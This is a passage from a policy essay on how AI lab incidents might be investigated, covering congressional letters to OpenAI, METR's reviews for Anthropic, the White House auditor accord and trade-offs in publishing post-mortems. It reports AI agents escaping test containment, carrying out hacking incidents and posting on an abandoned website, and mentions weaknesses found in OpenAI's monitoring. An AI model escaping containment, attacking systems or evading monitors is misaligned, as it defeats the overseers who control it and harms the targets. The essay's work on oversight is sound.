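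An investigator like this could have asked who approved the restart of OpenAI's tests on 7 July, and perhaps obtained the research model that OpenAI had locked away. But it would first need to know about the incident, and an AI lab may be the only one aware that its agents left a test, whereas an airline can't hide a crash. A public investigator would therefore depend on a reporting law with a much lower threshold than California's. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman, told The Indian Express that he could not be sure the attack was unprecedented, because companies do not have to report such failures.

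Finding independent experts is also difficult, since many of the people qualified to investigate work at AI labs or depend on the labs' cooperation. The NTSB's party system might help, because it would let a lab's engineers explain its systems while government staff wrote the analysis.

Other proposals focus on audits before anything goes wrong. A bipartisan House bill would require the most powerful models to undergo independent security audits by auditors accredited by the Department of Commerce, according to a news report reproduced by the Office of Ted Lieu. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) describes two laws of this kind that California has already enacted. By 2028 the state must designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new models, and by 2029 it must create a register of AI auditors. Audits could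 expose a weak control before an accident, but auditors do not normally reconstruct who knew what during one.

In a letter to OpenAI on 9 September, the Democratic senator Blumenthal (2026) asked whether the company had withheld anything from METR and Redwood. He requested a list of every incident in which its agents had escaped containment. Researchers had also found nearly 20,000 posts by agents on an abandoned German website, and Blumenthal asked when OpenAI first knew that its agents were using such sites. Finally, he asked whether the company had rejected any recommendations from its board's Safety and Security Committee.

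Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, sent OpenAI 16 questions for a subcommittee investigation, with answers due by 1 October. LaCasse quotes him as calling the company's conduct "reckless" before then. Congress can hold a company to account in public, but employees may be guarded with a politician who has already judged its conduct.

A letter cannot compel an answer, but House Democrats have discussed a select committee on AI with subpoena power. Their party won the House in November, so an inquiry with that power could begin in 2027. At the state level, Alabama has opened an investigation into the incidents, according to the OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news coverage.

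### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic signed an agreement in 2026 for METR to independently investigate its four hacking incidents. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks, but Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs. These are better terms than METR had at OpenAI, which restricted the period METR could study.

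The arrangement helped before METR began its investigation, because preparing files for the investigators led Anthropic to discover a fourth incident it had missed. METR did not appear to have published its findings by early December, so it is too early to say whether it could examine managers' decisions as well as the models.

METR's other work for Anthropic shows why reviewers need the right to publish. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, though Anthropic removed nothing. Two weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. This time Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most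 informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could state its main conclusions and describe what kinds of evidence were missing, but readers could not check most of the reasoning.

Both assessed risk rather than reviewing a failure. A company would face more pressure to cut material from an investigation that embarrassed it.

Anthropic has also given a team of six METR researchers the same access as its own employees. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", noting that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. John Strand, who owns another security firm, welcomed the decision and hoped it would become standard. Krell is right that six people cannot cover a whole lab, but a small team can still find serious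 faults. In three weeks, one employee each from METR and Redwood found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, according to METR's *Updates*.

### The White House accord's auditors

In September 2026 leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other major AI labs signed an accord at the White House promising to use independent outside auditors. The commitments are voluntary. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that companies still have considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they examine and what they publish.

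The same article reports that Anthropic chose Accenture, a consulting company, as its first "embedded evaluator", an outside assessor that works inside the lab. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has yet settled the standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding. It will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that nobody with other significant business with a lab should do this work.

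Their objection is sound, because even if Accenture does careful work, it could lose a valuable partner by publishing an unwelcome finding. All large developers could instead pay a levy to a body that chose the auditors. This would weaken the financial tie between auditors and developers without requiring non-profits to do the work at their own expense.

### How much to publish

Labs have good reasons to withhold some findings. A detailed account of how an agent broke into a system could help someone repeat the attack, at least until the owners fix the flaw. Details of a training run could help competitors. Neither reason justifies withholding when a manager received a warning or why staff decided that a test could continue. Other labs could learn from those facts, and they reveal little about how to build a model or attack a network.

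The risk that publication will make employees less candid is harder to dismiss. Suppose, using invented figures, that employees would tell investigators 90% of what they know in confidence, but only 60% if they expected it to be published. An inquiry that kept its interviews confidential and published half of what it learned would give the public 45% of what employees know, compared with 60% from an open inquiry. But the people making the repairs would have 90% instead of 60%. If the main aim is to prevent another failure at the same company, confidentiality may be worth telling the public less. It may not be if other companies need the lesson, or if the public needs to judge whether to trust the company.

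An investigator could keep interviews confidential but publish the timeline, decisions, causes and repairs. It could publish security details later, once the flaws were fixed. People who reported their own honest mistakes could be protected much as pilots are, while the company would remain responsible for the harm.

SB 53 contains two rules that would suit such a system, although neither applies to incident reports as such. The first forbids false statements about catastrophic risk but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A company should therefore not have to fear punishment for publishing an honest early explanation that later proves wrong, as Anthropic's did. The second requires a developer that redacts its published safety documents to describe and justify the redactions where it safely can, and to keep the full version for five years. If the same rule covered post-mortems,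 a later investigator could check whether the company had redacted material to protect a secret or its reputation.
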